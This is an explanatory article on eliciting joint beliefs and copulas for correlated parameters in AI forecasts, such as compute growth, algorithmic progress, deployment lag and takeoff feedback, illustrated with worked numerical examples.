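# Eliciting joint beliefs about correlated parameters in AI forecasts

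## Why are separate forecasts of each parameter not enough?

Many AI forecasts come from a model with a few uncertain parameters. One may be the growth of compute, the computing power used to train AI systems. Others may be the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, or the deployment lag, the time between AI being able to do a task and being widely used for it. The forecaster assigns a probability distribution to each parameter, runs the model thousands of times with values drawn from those distributions, and counts how often a milestone arrives by a given year. The same method can give a distribution for takeoff speed, how quickly AI moves from one stated level of capability to a much higher one.

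These uncertain numbers are the model's parameters. A prior is the probability distribution over them before anyone uses new data, and when data are scarce, it has to come from people. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning an expert's beliefs into probabilities. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) include both the questioning and any computation that turns the answers into a well-defined distribution. One technical obstacle they list to wider use of elicitation is that methods often handle a model's priors one at a time instead of jointly.

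Forecasting each parameter separately is an old and common habit. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, reviewed the literature and found extensive guidance for eliciting a single quantity but very little for eliciting several at once. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) still describes the elicitation of dependence as underdeveloped, and says that methods in health economics often elicit only one quantity at a time. A forecaster who works this way ends up with a good distribution for each parameter but without the description of how the parameters depend on each other that the model needs to run.

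### Marginal and joint distributions

A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one quantity taken alone. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values of several quantities. A joint distribution determines the marginal for each quantity, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals.

Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, makes the point with dice. Someone reports one number between 1 and 6 and invites a bet on another. If the numbers come from two separate throws, the first is no help with the bet. If the second number is always a copy of the first, the bet is a certainty. Each number taken alone is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6 in both set-ups, so no amount of care over the two marginals would tell them apart. One could add a third set-up, in which the second number is always seven minus the first. The marginals are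 again the same. The sum of the two numbers, however, is now always 7, whereas with two separate throws it ranges from 2 to 12 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and with copied numbers the standard deviation is 3.4. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; for a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean.)

Two quantities are dependent, for a given expert, if learning one would change that expert's beliefs about the other. Werner and colleagues call dependence "a property of an expert's belief about the quantities" and note that two people with different knowledge may disagree about it. Two AI forecasters could therefore publish identical distributions for compute growth and for algorithmic progress and still hold different views of the future. One might think that slow compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress,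 as in the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), where halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete.

A modeller who samples each parameter separately is still choosing a joint distribution, the one in which the parameters are independent. That choice may be right, but it is a claim about the world and needs the same justification as any other.

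### An example with two growth rates

The following example uses illustrative round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It involves effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that if better software reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the developer in effect has ten times the compute budget.

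Growth of this kind is easiest to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Because effective compute is a product, the OOMs of its two factors add. Let c be the growth of physical compute and a the growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in OOMs a year. Suppose some capability requires 6 OOMs more effective compute than exists today. If both rates hold steady, the waiting time in years is

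T = 6 / (c + a).

The expert's beliefs about c and a are both normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean is 0.6 for c and 0.5 for a.

The means are close to published estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by 0.7 OOM a year since 2020, and that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by 0.40 OOM a year. A rate of 0.5 OOM a year is about 3.2-fold, close to the three estimates of algorithmic progress that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares, which are all around three- to fourfold a year. The standard deviation of 0.2 for *a* is much too small, which will matter below.

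One belief is still missing. Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly two quantities move together in a straight line: at 1 they rise and fall in lockstep, at -1 one rises exactly as the other falls, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Call the correlation between the two growth rates ρ (the Greek letter rho), and suppose for now that c and a are jointly normal, so that ρ settles the whole of their dependence. The same two marginals then give these results:

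| Correlation of c and a | Standard deviation of c + a | Arrival within 4 years | Median | More than 10 years | Middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.7 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 5.5 years | 0.1% | 4.6 to 6.7 years |
| 0 | 0.28 | 8% | 5.5 years | 4% | 4.1 to 8.1 years |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 14% | 5.5 years | 9% | 3.8 to 9.6 years |

All of it follows from the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum:

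Var(c + a) = Var(c) + Var(a) + 2ρ × SD(c) × SD(a).

With the numbers above this is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08ρ, or 0.08 × (1 + ρ). Arrival within four years requires c + a to reach 1.5 OOMs a year, which is 0.4 above its mean of 1.1. At a correlation of -0.7 that is 2.6 standard deviations away and very unlikely. At 0 it is 1.4 standard deviations away, and at 0.7 only 1.1. A wait of more than ten years requires c + a to fall below 0.6, which is 3.2, 1.8 or 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. (The last of these cases includes a chance of about one in 700 that total growth is zero or negative and the capability never arrives. Because of such cases T has no finite mean, so medians and probabilities are the right way to describe it.)

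As with the dice, the sum varies more when the rates tend to move together, because good years for chips tend to coincide with good years for algorithms. When the rates tend to move in opposite directions, a disappointing year for chips tends to come with a good year for algorithms, and the sum hardly changes.

The median is 5.5 years in every row, because the bell curve for c + a stays centred on 1.1 however wide it becomes. People usually quote the median from a timeline forecast, but it does not show the assumption about dependence that moves the four-year probability from one in 200 to one in seven. Anyone who checks a model by asking whether the median looks sensible will miss that assumption. Assuming independence understates the chance of arrival within four years by a factor of less than two if the true correlation is 0.7, but overstates it sixteenfold if the true correlation is -0.7.

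Correlation also affects how a forecast should change with new evidence. Suppose physical compute turns out to grow at 0.4 OOM a year, one standard deviation below what the expert expected. If the two growth rates are independent, the estimate for algorithms stays at 0.5, total growth is 0.9, and the median wait rises from 5.5 years to 6.7. If their correlation is 0.7, the expert should also lower the estimate for algorithms to 0.36, and the median wait rises to 7.9 years. If it is -0.7, the estimate for algorithms should rise to 0.64, and the median wait rises only to 5.8 years. A reader who has only the marginals cannot tell which of these revisions follows from the expert's beliefs.

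### When a correlation matters

Wide use of a capability can lag behind the capability itself, so a forecast of economic effects adds a deployment lag to the capability date. If, for example, the capability date and the lag each have a standard deviation of 2 years, the variance of their sum is 4 + 4 + 8ρ, where ρ is their correlation. The standard deviation of the sum is 2.0 years at a correlation of -0.5, 2.8 years at 0, and 3.5 years at 0.5. At -0.5, the lag adds nothing to the forecaster's uncertainty about the final date, even though the lag is as uncertain as the capability date.

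Not every correlation has this much leverage. For a model whose output Y depends on two inputs x and z, a standard approximation for small changes is

Var(Y) ≈ s² Var(x) + t² Var(z) + 2ρ × s × t × SD(x) × SD(z),

where s is the change in the output for each unit of change in x, and t is the same for z. The correlation appears only in the last term, multiplied by both standard deviations and both sensitivities. If any of those four is close to zero, the expert's view of the correlation hardly affects the spread of the output. Cut the standard deviation of the lag from 2 years to 0.2, for instance, and moving the correlation from -0.5 to 0.5 moves the standard deviation of the final date only from 1.9 to 2.1 years. An interviewer with an hour of an expert's time could spend it far better elsewhere.

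AI forecasts often have the opposite problem, because the uncertainties are large. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one analyst's personal best guess of tenfold software progress a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Read as a normal distribution in OOMs, that interval has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.55, nearly three times the figure in the running example. The correlation term grows in the same proportion. Other analysts' estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached falls by 1.76 OOMs a year. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since these sources measure somewhat different things. But the wider an expert's honest marginal for a is, the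 more the forecast depends on what the expert believes about a and c together.

The formula also shows which sign of correlation makes the date more uncertain. Two growth rates push the date the same way, so positive correlation between them spreads it out. Faster compute growth brings wide use forward, while a longer deployment lag delays it, so negative correlation between those two spreads the date out. In the running example, each extra 0.1 OOM a year of compute growth brings the capability forward by about half a year. If the lag has a standard deviation of 2 years and is independent of the other parameters, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 2.4 years for the date of wide use. This rises to 2.8 years if fast compute growth tends to come with short lags, at a correlation of -0.5, and falls to 2.0 years at a correlation of 0.5. Advice to "assume some positive correlation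 to be safe" is therefore not safe unless someone has first worked out the signs.

### What a correlation leaves open

When parameters are jointly normal, the separate forecasts and one correlation for each pair determine the joint distribution. This does not hold outside the normal family and its close relatives, and *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2002) traces a set of common errors to the assumption that it does. Two of these errors, which *An invitation to coupling and copulas* (2015) restates, bear directly on forecasting models. The first is the belief that marginals and a correlation determine the joint distribution, and the second is the belief that any correlation between -1 and 1 is possible whatever the marginals.

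The running example shows the second pitfall when the units change. Some forecasters think in OOMs a year, others in multiples a year ("threefold", "fivefold"). For the same beliefs, a correlation of -0.7 between c and a in OOMs becomes -0.58 between the corresponding multiples, because taking powers of ten stretches the high values and squeezes the low ones. Even a correlation of -1 in OOMs becomes only -0.81 between the multiples, so an expert who works in multiples and reports -0.9 has given an impossible value.

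Rank correlation avoids this trouble because it uses only the order of the values. It measures whether higher outcomes of one quantity tend to go with higher outcomes of the other. Changing from OOMs to multiples preserves the order, so the rank correlation stays the same. But it is still a single number, which can miss some of the dependence between two quantities. Suppose an expert thinks that algorithms improve quickly when compute is booming, because researchers can run more experiments, and also when compute is scarce, because they have to economise. The two effects could cancel and give a correlation of zero on either measure, even though news about compute would change what this expert expects of algorithms.

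The copula is the part of a joint distribution that the marginals leave out, and it contains all the dependence between the quantities. Forecasters can find it by replacing each value with its percentile in its own marginal distribution. Compute growth of 0.6 OOM a year becomes "50th percentile", and 0.8 becomes "84th percentile". Every quantity then has the same marginal, with all percentiles equally likely, so any pattern that remains between the percentiles is dependence. *An Introduction to Copulas* (Haugh, 2016) sets out the theorem behind this, which Abe Sklar proved in 1959. It states that every joint distribution consists of marginals joined by a copula, which is unique when the quantities are continuous, and that any marginals joined by any copula make a valid joint distribution.

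The converse half of the theorem lets anyone who has already collected an expert's marginals keep them and add the copula once it is known. But it also means that the marginals place no restriction on the copula. They limit the joint probabilities only through arithmetic bounds, which Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding worked out independently. If an expert gives a 10% chance to very fast compute growth and a 10% chance to very fast algorithmic progress, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It would be 1% if the two were independent.

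In the running example, if the expert states only the two marginals, the chance of arrival within four years can be anything from 0 to 32%, and the chance of a wait of more than ten years can be anything from 0 to 21%. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* suggests bounds of this general kind when there is no defensible information about dependence. These bounds avoid unsupported assumptions, but they are often too wide to act on.

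The chance of early arrival can be as high as 32%, twice the 16% given by perfect positive correlation, where both rates are fast or slow together. A joint distribution reaches 32% by taking the fastest 32% of outcomes for each rate and matching them in reverse, so that the most extreme value of one is paired with the least extreme value of the other. Every such pair then meets or exceeds the threshold of 1.5 OOMs a year, and no pair exceeds it at the expense of another. Nobody is likely to believe in this arrangement, but it shows that assuming perfect correlation as the worst case is a mistake. Haugh lists the financial version of this mistake, about the size of extreme losses on two investments held together, among the common fallacies about correlation.

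Most modellers who want dependence use a normal (or Gaussian) copula, which links the percentiles of two quantities as if the quantities were jointly normal, with a correlation the modeller sets. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) uses one to join separate distributions for economic variables, and describes the step as "at best a second-best solution" to a full joint assessment. The normal copula's weakness is in tail dependence, the tendency of extreme values of two quantities to occur together. At any correlation short of 1, the chance that one quantity lies above a high percentile, given that the other does, falls to zero as the percentile approaches 100. This assumption proved costly in finance, where the normal copula was the standard model for pricing bundles of loans before the 2008 crisis. Haugh remarks that this is how it became infamous.

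Other copulas behave differently at the same correlation. Haugh compares the normal copula with one named after Emil Gumbel, in which extreme high values tend to come together. Haugh drew 5,000 points from each, with identical normal marginals and a correlation of about 0.7 in both cases. Large joint moves are visibly more common in the Gumbel plot. Applied to the two growth rates of the running example, the comparison gives the following chances that compute growth lies in the same extreme as algorithmic progress:

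| If algorithmic progress is in its | Normal copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| fastest 5% | 39% | 60% |
| fastest 1% | 27% | 59% |
| slowest 5% | 39% | 29% |
| slowest 1% | 27% | 15% |

Both columns have the same marginals and a correlation of about 0.7, and their rank correlations agree to two decimal places. If both rates fall in their fastest 1%, the capability arrives in under three years. The normal copula gives that combination a probability of 0.27%, and the Gumbel copula gives it 0.59%. If both rates fall in their slowest 1%, the wait is more than 35 years. The probability of that combination is 0.27% under the normal copula and 0.15% under the Gumbel.

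The Gumbel copula can also be reversed, so that the slow extremes cluster and the fast ones do not. This would suit an expert who thinks that a collapse in investment would stop everything at once, while a breakthrough in algorithms could come at any time. The reversed version more than doubles the normal copula's probability of the 35-year stall and nearly halves its probability of the three-year arrival. These probabilities are small, so the choice of copula matters little to a forecaster who cares mainly about the median. It matters more to one judging the risk of a very early arrival, which is roughly four times as likely under the original Gumbel copula as under the reversed one. Both versions have the same correlation, so a stated correlation of 0.7 does not help the forecaster choose between them.

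## Why would compute growth, algorithmic progress and deployment lag depend on one another?

Two parameters of an AI forecast can depend on each other for at least five reasons: they may have a common cause, one may influence the other directly, they may feed back on each other over time, some combinations of values may be logically impossible, or the forecaster may have estimated both from the same evidence. For compute and algorithms, the causal reasons mostly produce a positive correlation and the shared evidence a negative one, so an expert who considers only one reason can easily report the wrong sign.

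### Investment, and what logic rules out

Investment is the obvious common cause. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying three quantities: software quality, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent. Investment raises all three because it pays for research on algorithms and chips as well as for the training run. A forecaster who is unsure whether the AI boom will last should therefore expect plentiful chips to come with large research staffs and many experiments. If swings in investment account for half the variance of each growth rate in the running example, move both rates in the same direction, and are the only link between them, the correlation between the two rates is 0.5.

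That number does not determine what to conclude from a particular piece of news. Suppose an earthquake cuts the supply of chips but leaves AI companies' budgets untouched. If investment is the only link between compute growth and algorithmic progress, forecasters have no reason to lower their estimate of algorithmic progress and some reason to raise it, because companies can spend the money left over from chips on hiring researchers. If researchers need chips to make progress, the estimate should fall.

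Some of the dependence comes from arithmetic rather than economics. Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the second kind takes 4 OOMs more effective compute than training the first, though anything from 1 to 8 seems plausible. Until AI reaches the 20% mark, this gap cannot exceed the total increase in effective compute still needed for full automation. A forecaster who draws the gap and the total independently will therefore produce some impossible cases. If the total is spread evenly from 0 to 10 OOMs and the gap evenly from 1 to 8 (ranges chosen for illustration), 45% of the draws are impossible. Discarding them creates a correlation of about 0.45 that the forecaster did not specify, and lowers the mean gap from 4.5 OOMs to 3.8. In Davidson's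 simulation, the same conflict lowers the median gap to about 3.3 OOMs and shortens the median takeoff by about a year. A normal copula describes this kind of dependence poorly because one corner of the joint distribution is empty.

### From experiments to algorithms

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so compute also influences algorithms directly. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes its equation for this from the economics of research:

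dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Both λ and β are positive.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, g_A, which is proportional to A^(-β) × E^λ. For g_A to be steady, that product has to stay constant. The product itself grows at the rate λg_E - βg_A, where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute, and setting this to zero gives

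g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

Growth tends to return to this value. When algorithms improve more slowly, compute grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so research speeds up. The reverse happens when they improve faster. If λ is 1 and experimental compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year, a small deviation halves in about six months.

In the running example, compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year and algorithms improve by 0.5, so λ/β would be 0.83 if experimental and training compute grow at the same rate. If compute growth is 0.4 instead, algorithmic growth falls to 0.33 and the wait rises from 5.5 years to 8.2. If the two growth rates were independent, algorithmic growth would stay at 0.5 and the wait would rise only to 6.7 years.

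An expert who knew λ/β exactly would treat the two growth rates as perfectly correlated. Nobody knows it exactly. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log g_A = log(λ/β) + log g_E.

Suppose log g_E has a standard deviation of 0.3, so that one standard deviation raises g_E by roughly a third or lowers it by a quarter. Suppose also that log(λ/β) is independent of log g_E and has a standard deviation of 0.4. The variance of log g_A is then 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Its covariance with log g_E is 0.09, the variance of log g_E, because log(λ/β) is independent of log g_E. The correlation between log g_A and log g_E is therefore 0.09 / (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.6.

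This correlation depends as much on the expert's uncertainty as on how research works. If the standard deviation of log(λ/β) is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.35. If it stays at 0.4 but the expert is surer about compute growth, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.24. In all of these cases, halving compute growth halves the rate of algorithmic progress. Two experts who report correlations of 0.24 and 0.6 to an interviewer may therefore agree completely about the mechanism.

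The equation leaves out the researchers. An appendix to the same paper adds their labour, L, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1-α)g_E + αg_L].

If labour has half the weight in algorithmic progress and had been growing as fast as compute, halving compute growth alone lowers algorithmic growth by only a quarter. If labour growth also halves, algorithmic growth halves too. The strength of the direct link between compute and algorithmic progress therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects investment to move both compute and labour.

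The paper's experimental evidence supports a different step of the model, the one from effective compute to capability. Capability is measured by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a language model can complete half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same and training compute varies, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, although the curve levelled off somewhat at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress remains an assumption.

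### How strong is the link?

Compute can also raise the value of algorithms that already exist. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10^15 FLOP (floating-point operations) and multiplies it by 1,000 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that adopts such an algorithm and then only buys more chips will appear to improve its algorithms every year, even if it develops no new ones.

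The main evidence that this has happened comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of the savings were less than twofold and did not appear to change with scale. The exception was the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

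Together, the innovations studied yield a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two innovations that depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about twentyfold.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate that a series of modern transformers, trained with ever more compute, gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, or 0.21 OOM. Training compute grew by about 0.61 OOM a year over the same period, so each OOM of compute brought roughly a third of an OOM of measured algorithmic progress. If the two growth rates in the running example each have a standard deviation of 0.2, this effect alone implies a correlation of about 0.35. An expert could reasonably be much more uncertain about algorithmic progress,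 and if its standard deviation is 0.55, the same slope implies a correlation of only 0.13.

The same series of models shows no growth in efficiency when the baseline is a current transformer, so the link to compute also disappears. An expert therefore cannot say how much algorithmic progress depends on compute without a specified baseline.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho points out in an Epoch AI newsletter that the conclusions about frontier models rest on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Some progress also does not need scale. In an experiment for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5 times even on a small model.

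Ho also observes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is an example of how much data can help. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using 3% of the training compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Ho's observation is decent evidence against a tight link between algorithmic progress and training compute, but weaker evidence against a link to experimental compute, which may have kept growing. AI companies also spend billions on data, so if data is the main driver, algorithmic progress may still rise and fall with chip purchases because the same investors pay for both.

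Historical data do not settle how algorithmic progress depends on compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted several statistical models to results from about 230 language models. Versions in which the returns to scale changed over time predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version, in which those returns stayed fixed. For its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that better algorithms raise capability equally at every level of compute. If they instead make capability rise more steeply with compute, the gain depends on scale, and the paper leaves measuring that effect to future work. A positive link between compute growth and algorithmic progress has fair support, but a one-for-one link, in which halving one halves the other, has much less.

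### Dividing the credit for past progress

The experts' own evidence, however, points to a negative correlation between the estimated contributions of compute and algorithms. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of past performance gains to compute and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The ranges are wide partly because developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. Because the two shares add up to 100%, a higher estimate for one means a lower estimate for the other.

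Suppose effective compute is known to have grown by 1.1 OOMs a year. If physical compute grew by 0.6, algorithms contributed the other 0.5. If developers turn out to have used more chips than outsiders thought, and physical compute actually grew by 0.8, algorithms contributed only 0.3. Such revisions are quite possible because outsiders often do not know how much compute a model took to train.

The trade-off remains even when everyone knows the amount of compute, because the returns to compute are also uncertain. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) considers laboratories with unobserved differences in the quality of their algorithms. If those with better algorithms also train on more data, a statistical fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data. If they instead feel less need to scale up, the error is reversed. In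 simulations with true algorithmic progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5.

Whitfill cautions that the exact sizes depend on the simulation's assumptions, but one comparison hints that the real error could be large. The exponent for returns to data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' historical fit. If selection explains the whole gap, their estimate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho nevertheless calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the earlier paper.

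Even an expert who believes in a strong causal link faces this trade-off. Suppose an expert starts with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year for each past growth rate and a correlation of 0.6 between them, then learns their sum with a standard error of 0.1 OOM a year. By the usual rules for updating normal distributions, the correlation becomes -0.55. The expert's view of how research works is unchanged, but now that the sum is approximately known, a higher value for one rate implies a lower expected value for the other.

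The right correlation depends on how the forecast uses the estimates. A model that estimates past rates and extends them unchanged should use the negative correlation. A forecast of what would happen to algorithmic progress if compute growth slowed after 2027 should use the positive one. A model could also use both, sampling past rates with a negative correlation and then adding future departures from those rates with a positive one. An expert asked only for "the correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress" has to guess which one is meant.

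### Feedback and the speed of takeoff

Constant growth rates are no longer a reasonable assumption once AI does much of the research that improves AI. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives progress and about 5 years if AI also automates part of the work. With that automation, compute, algorithms and research effort raise one another, so faster growth in one implies faster growth in the others.

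Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a simple version in which AI supplies all the research labour. That labour grows in proportion to the quality of software, A, so that

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ - β.

In this version λ measures the returns to research labour instead of experimental compute, and c is a constant. The number ε is the excess of those returns over the rising difficulty of ideas. Software grows at the rate g = c × A^ε. If ε is positive, g rises as A does, at the rate dg/dt = εg². It follows that 1/g falls by ε in each unit of time and reaches zero after a wait of

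1/(εg).

At that point the equation gives infinite growth, which is a sign that the model has broken down rather than a prediction. The time until then is still a useful measure of how abrupt the feedback would be. It is about 17 months if ε = 0.39 and software currently doubles every 4.5 months.

Very long waits come from values of ε just above zero. The wait exceeds t only if ε is below 1/(gt), which for large t has a probability of about p/(gt), where p is the probability density of ε at zero. Doubling t therefore only halves the probability, and the expected wait is infinite even if the forecaster is certain that ε is positive. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a published 90% interval for λ/β of 0.73 to 2.09, which includes the critical value of 1. If the feedback is strong enough to run away, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it exceeds five years and a 7% chance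 that it exceeds ten. They stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI development.

Their calculation holds g fixed. If g is also uncertain, the 1/g in the formula becomes the average of 1/g over cases where ε is close to zero. The long tail therefore depends on what the expert expects current growth (g) to be if the excess returns (ε) are tiny. The marginal distributions of g and ε don't provide this information. The short tail depends on how likely g and ε are to both be high.

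The effect is easy to see if ε and g are jointly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are jointly normal. Keep the 17-month median and give log ε a standard deviation of 0.8 and log g one of 0.5. The chance of a wait under six months is 7% if the logs have a correlation of -0.5, 14% if they are independent and 18% at a correlation of 0.5. The chance of a wait over five years is 3%, 9% and 13%. (A lognormal has no density at zero, so the longest waits are rarer here than in the calculation above.)

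It is also unclear whether g and ε are positively or negatively correlated. Analysts estimate the returns to research partly by comparing software progress with the growth of research effort. For the same effort, faster measured progress implies higher returns, so a higher g suggests a higher ε. But if software has improved quickly mainly because ever larger training runs have benefited scale-dependent algorithms, that progress gives AI researchers little help when compute is fixed, and ε could be low even though g is high. In the compute-slowdown model, which is the extreme version of this case, experimental compute is the only input to research, so more AI labour cannot set off an explosion by itself. An expert who believes in that bottleneck should not also assign a high ε to software feedback.

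Evidence of how strong the feedback is today is still indirect. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 days of AI agent work for each human workday, but they note that runtime does not measure effective research labour. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents produced in their first tests of open-ended AI research.

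### Why experts disagree about the sign for deployment lag

Delay also matters inside the research loop. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay before better software can contribute to research, their model no longer produces infinite growth, however short the delay. Growth is still extremely fast, with the logarithm of A doubling about every six months when the delay is three months and λ/β is 1.39. A laboratory can put its own model to work long before hospitals or courts do, so a forecaster may need one lag for use in AI research and another for the wider economy.

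One view is that fast progress shortens the deployment lag in the wider economy. More capable systems need less supervision, and they can help rewrite the software and procedures that slow their adoption. Early adoption also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. On this view, fast compute growth goes with short lags. The extreme form of this view is that superintelligence will remove whatever slows adoption. Kapoor and colleagues attribute that belief to many AI chief executives and reject it.

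Their own view, in a November 2026 essay announcing a new research organisation, is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Taken literally, this suggests that the lag depends on when the capability arrives. Suppose the date when institutions are ready for some use of AI is independent of the date when AI becomes capable of it, and institutions are always the slower of the two. Each year earlier that the capability arrives then adds a year to the lag. If both dates have a standard deviation of 2 years, the capability date and the lag have a correlation of -0.71, and the date of wide use is only as uncertain as the date when institutions are ready.

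Fast progress could also lengthen the lag by provoking resistance. Kapoor and colleagues list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback among the factors that limit AI's impact, and cite opposition to self-driving cars despite their safety record. The further assumption that such resistance grows when change is sudden is a natural one. Faster progress may also bring more complex models, which could take longer to validate and so delay deployment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI spreads through safety-critical fields decades behind innovation, partly because more complex models are harder to validate.

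These arguments rest on proposed mechanisms rather than measurements of how the lag has varied with the pace of progress, and the relationship probably differs between sectors. A software company can adopt a better coding agent in a week, while a drug regulator may slow down when it receives many more applications. Kapoor and colleagues also want to make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. If such reforms succeed, a lag that institutions now set could begin to shrink as AI improves. An expert might reasonably believe that moderately fast progress shortens the lag and very fast progress lengthens it. The lag could then depend strongly on the pace of progress even if the correlation between them were near zero.

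## How do existing AI forecasts represent dependence?

A forecasting model can represent dependence in its equations, in how its inputs are sampled, or in both. If the equations make research speed up as compute grows, runs with more compute will also tend to have better algorithms, even if every input was sampled independently. But the forecaster's errors about the inputs may also be correlated, for example about growth in spending on chips and on researchers, and a model includes this only if the two growth rates are sampled as correlated. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model represents dependence in both ways, and is still the clearest case of a forecaster specifying by hand how the parameters depend on one another.

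### Davidson's correlation matrix

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* accompanies Davidson's report and summarises 10,000 simulations. For each parameter, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value (one that implies a faster takeoff). Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half. The exception is the compute needed to train AGI (here, AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional). Davidson took that distribution from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compares AI training with biological brains and evolution.

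Davidson then added correlations, and Open Philanthropy's summary of the report lists the most important. Growth rates of investment in different areas, such as software and chip research, are strongly correlated. AGI training requirements have a medium correlation with the effective FLOP gap, Davidson's name for the gap in effective compute between the 20% and 100% marks. Davidson reasons that if AGI needs some kind of training that uses a very large amount of compute, training with much less compute is more likely to be enough for the first 20%. Training requirements also have a medium correlation with investment growth, because if the requirements are low, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster.

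The summary describes these strengths in words and links to a spreadsheet with the full matrix. According to the instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users can change the rank correlations between "buckets" of parameters in one tab of the spreadsheet. Rank correlations suit a model with so many different units, but they don't determine which copula to use.

The strong correlation between investments could matter a great deal. Growth in effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software, computing power per dollar and dollars spent. If each has standard deviation s and each pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the sum is

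s × √(3 + 6ρ).

That is 1.7s if the three are independent and 2.8s if each pair has a correlation of 0.8 (a number chosen for illustration). The correlation therefore makes the range of growth rates about 60% wider.

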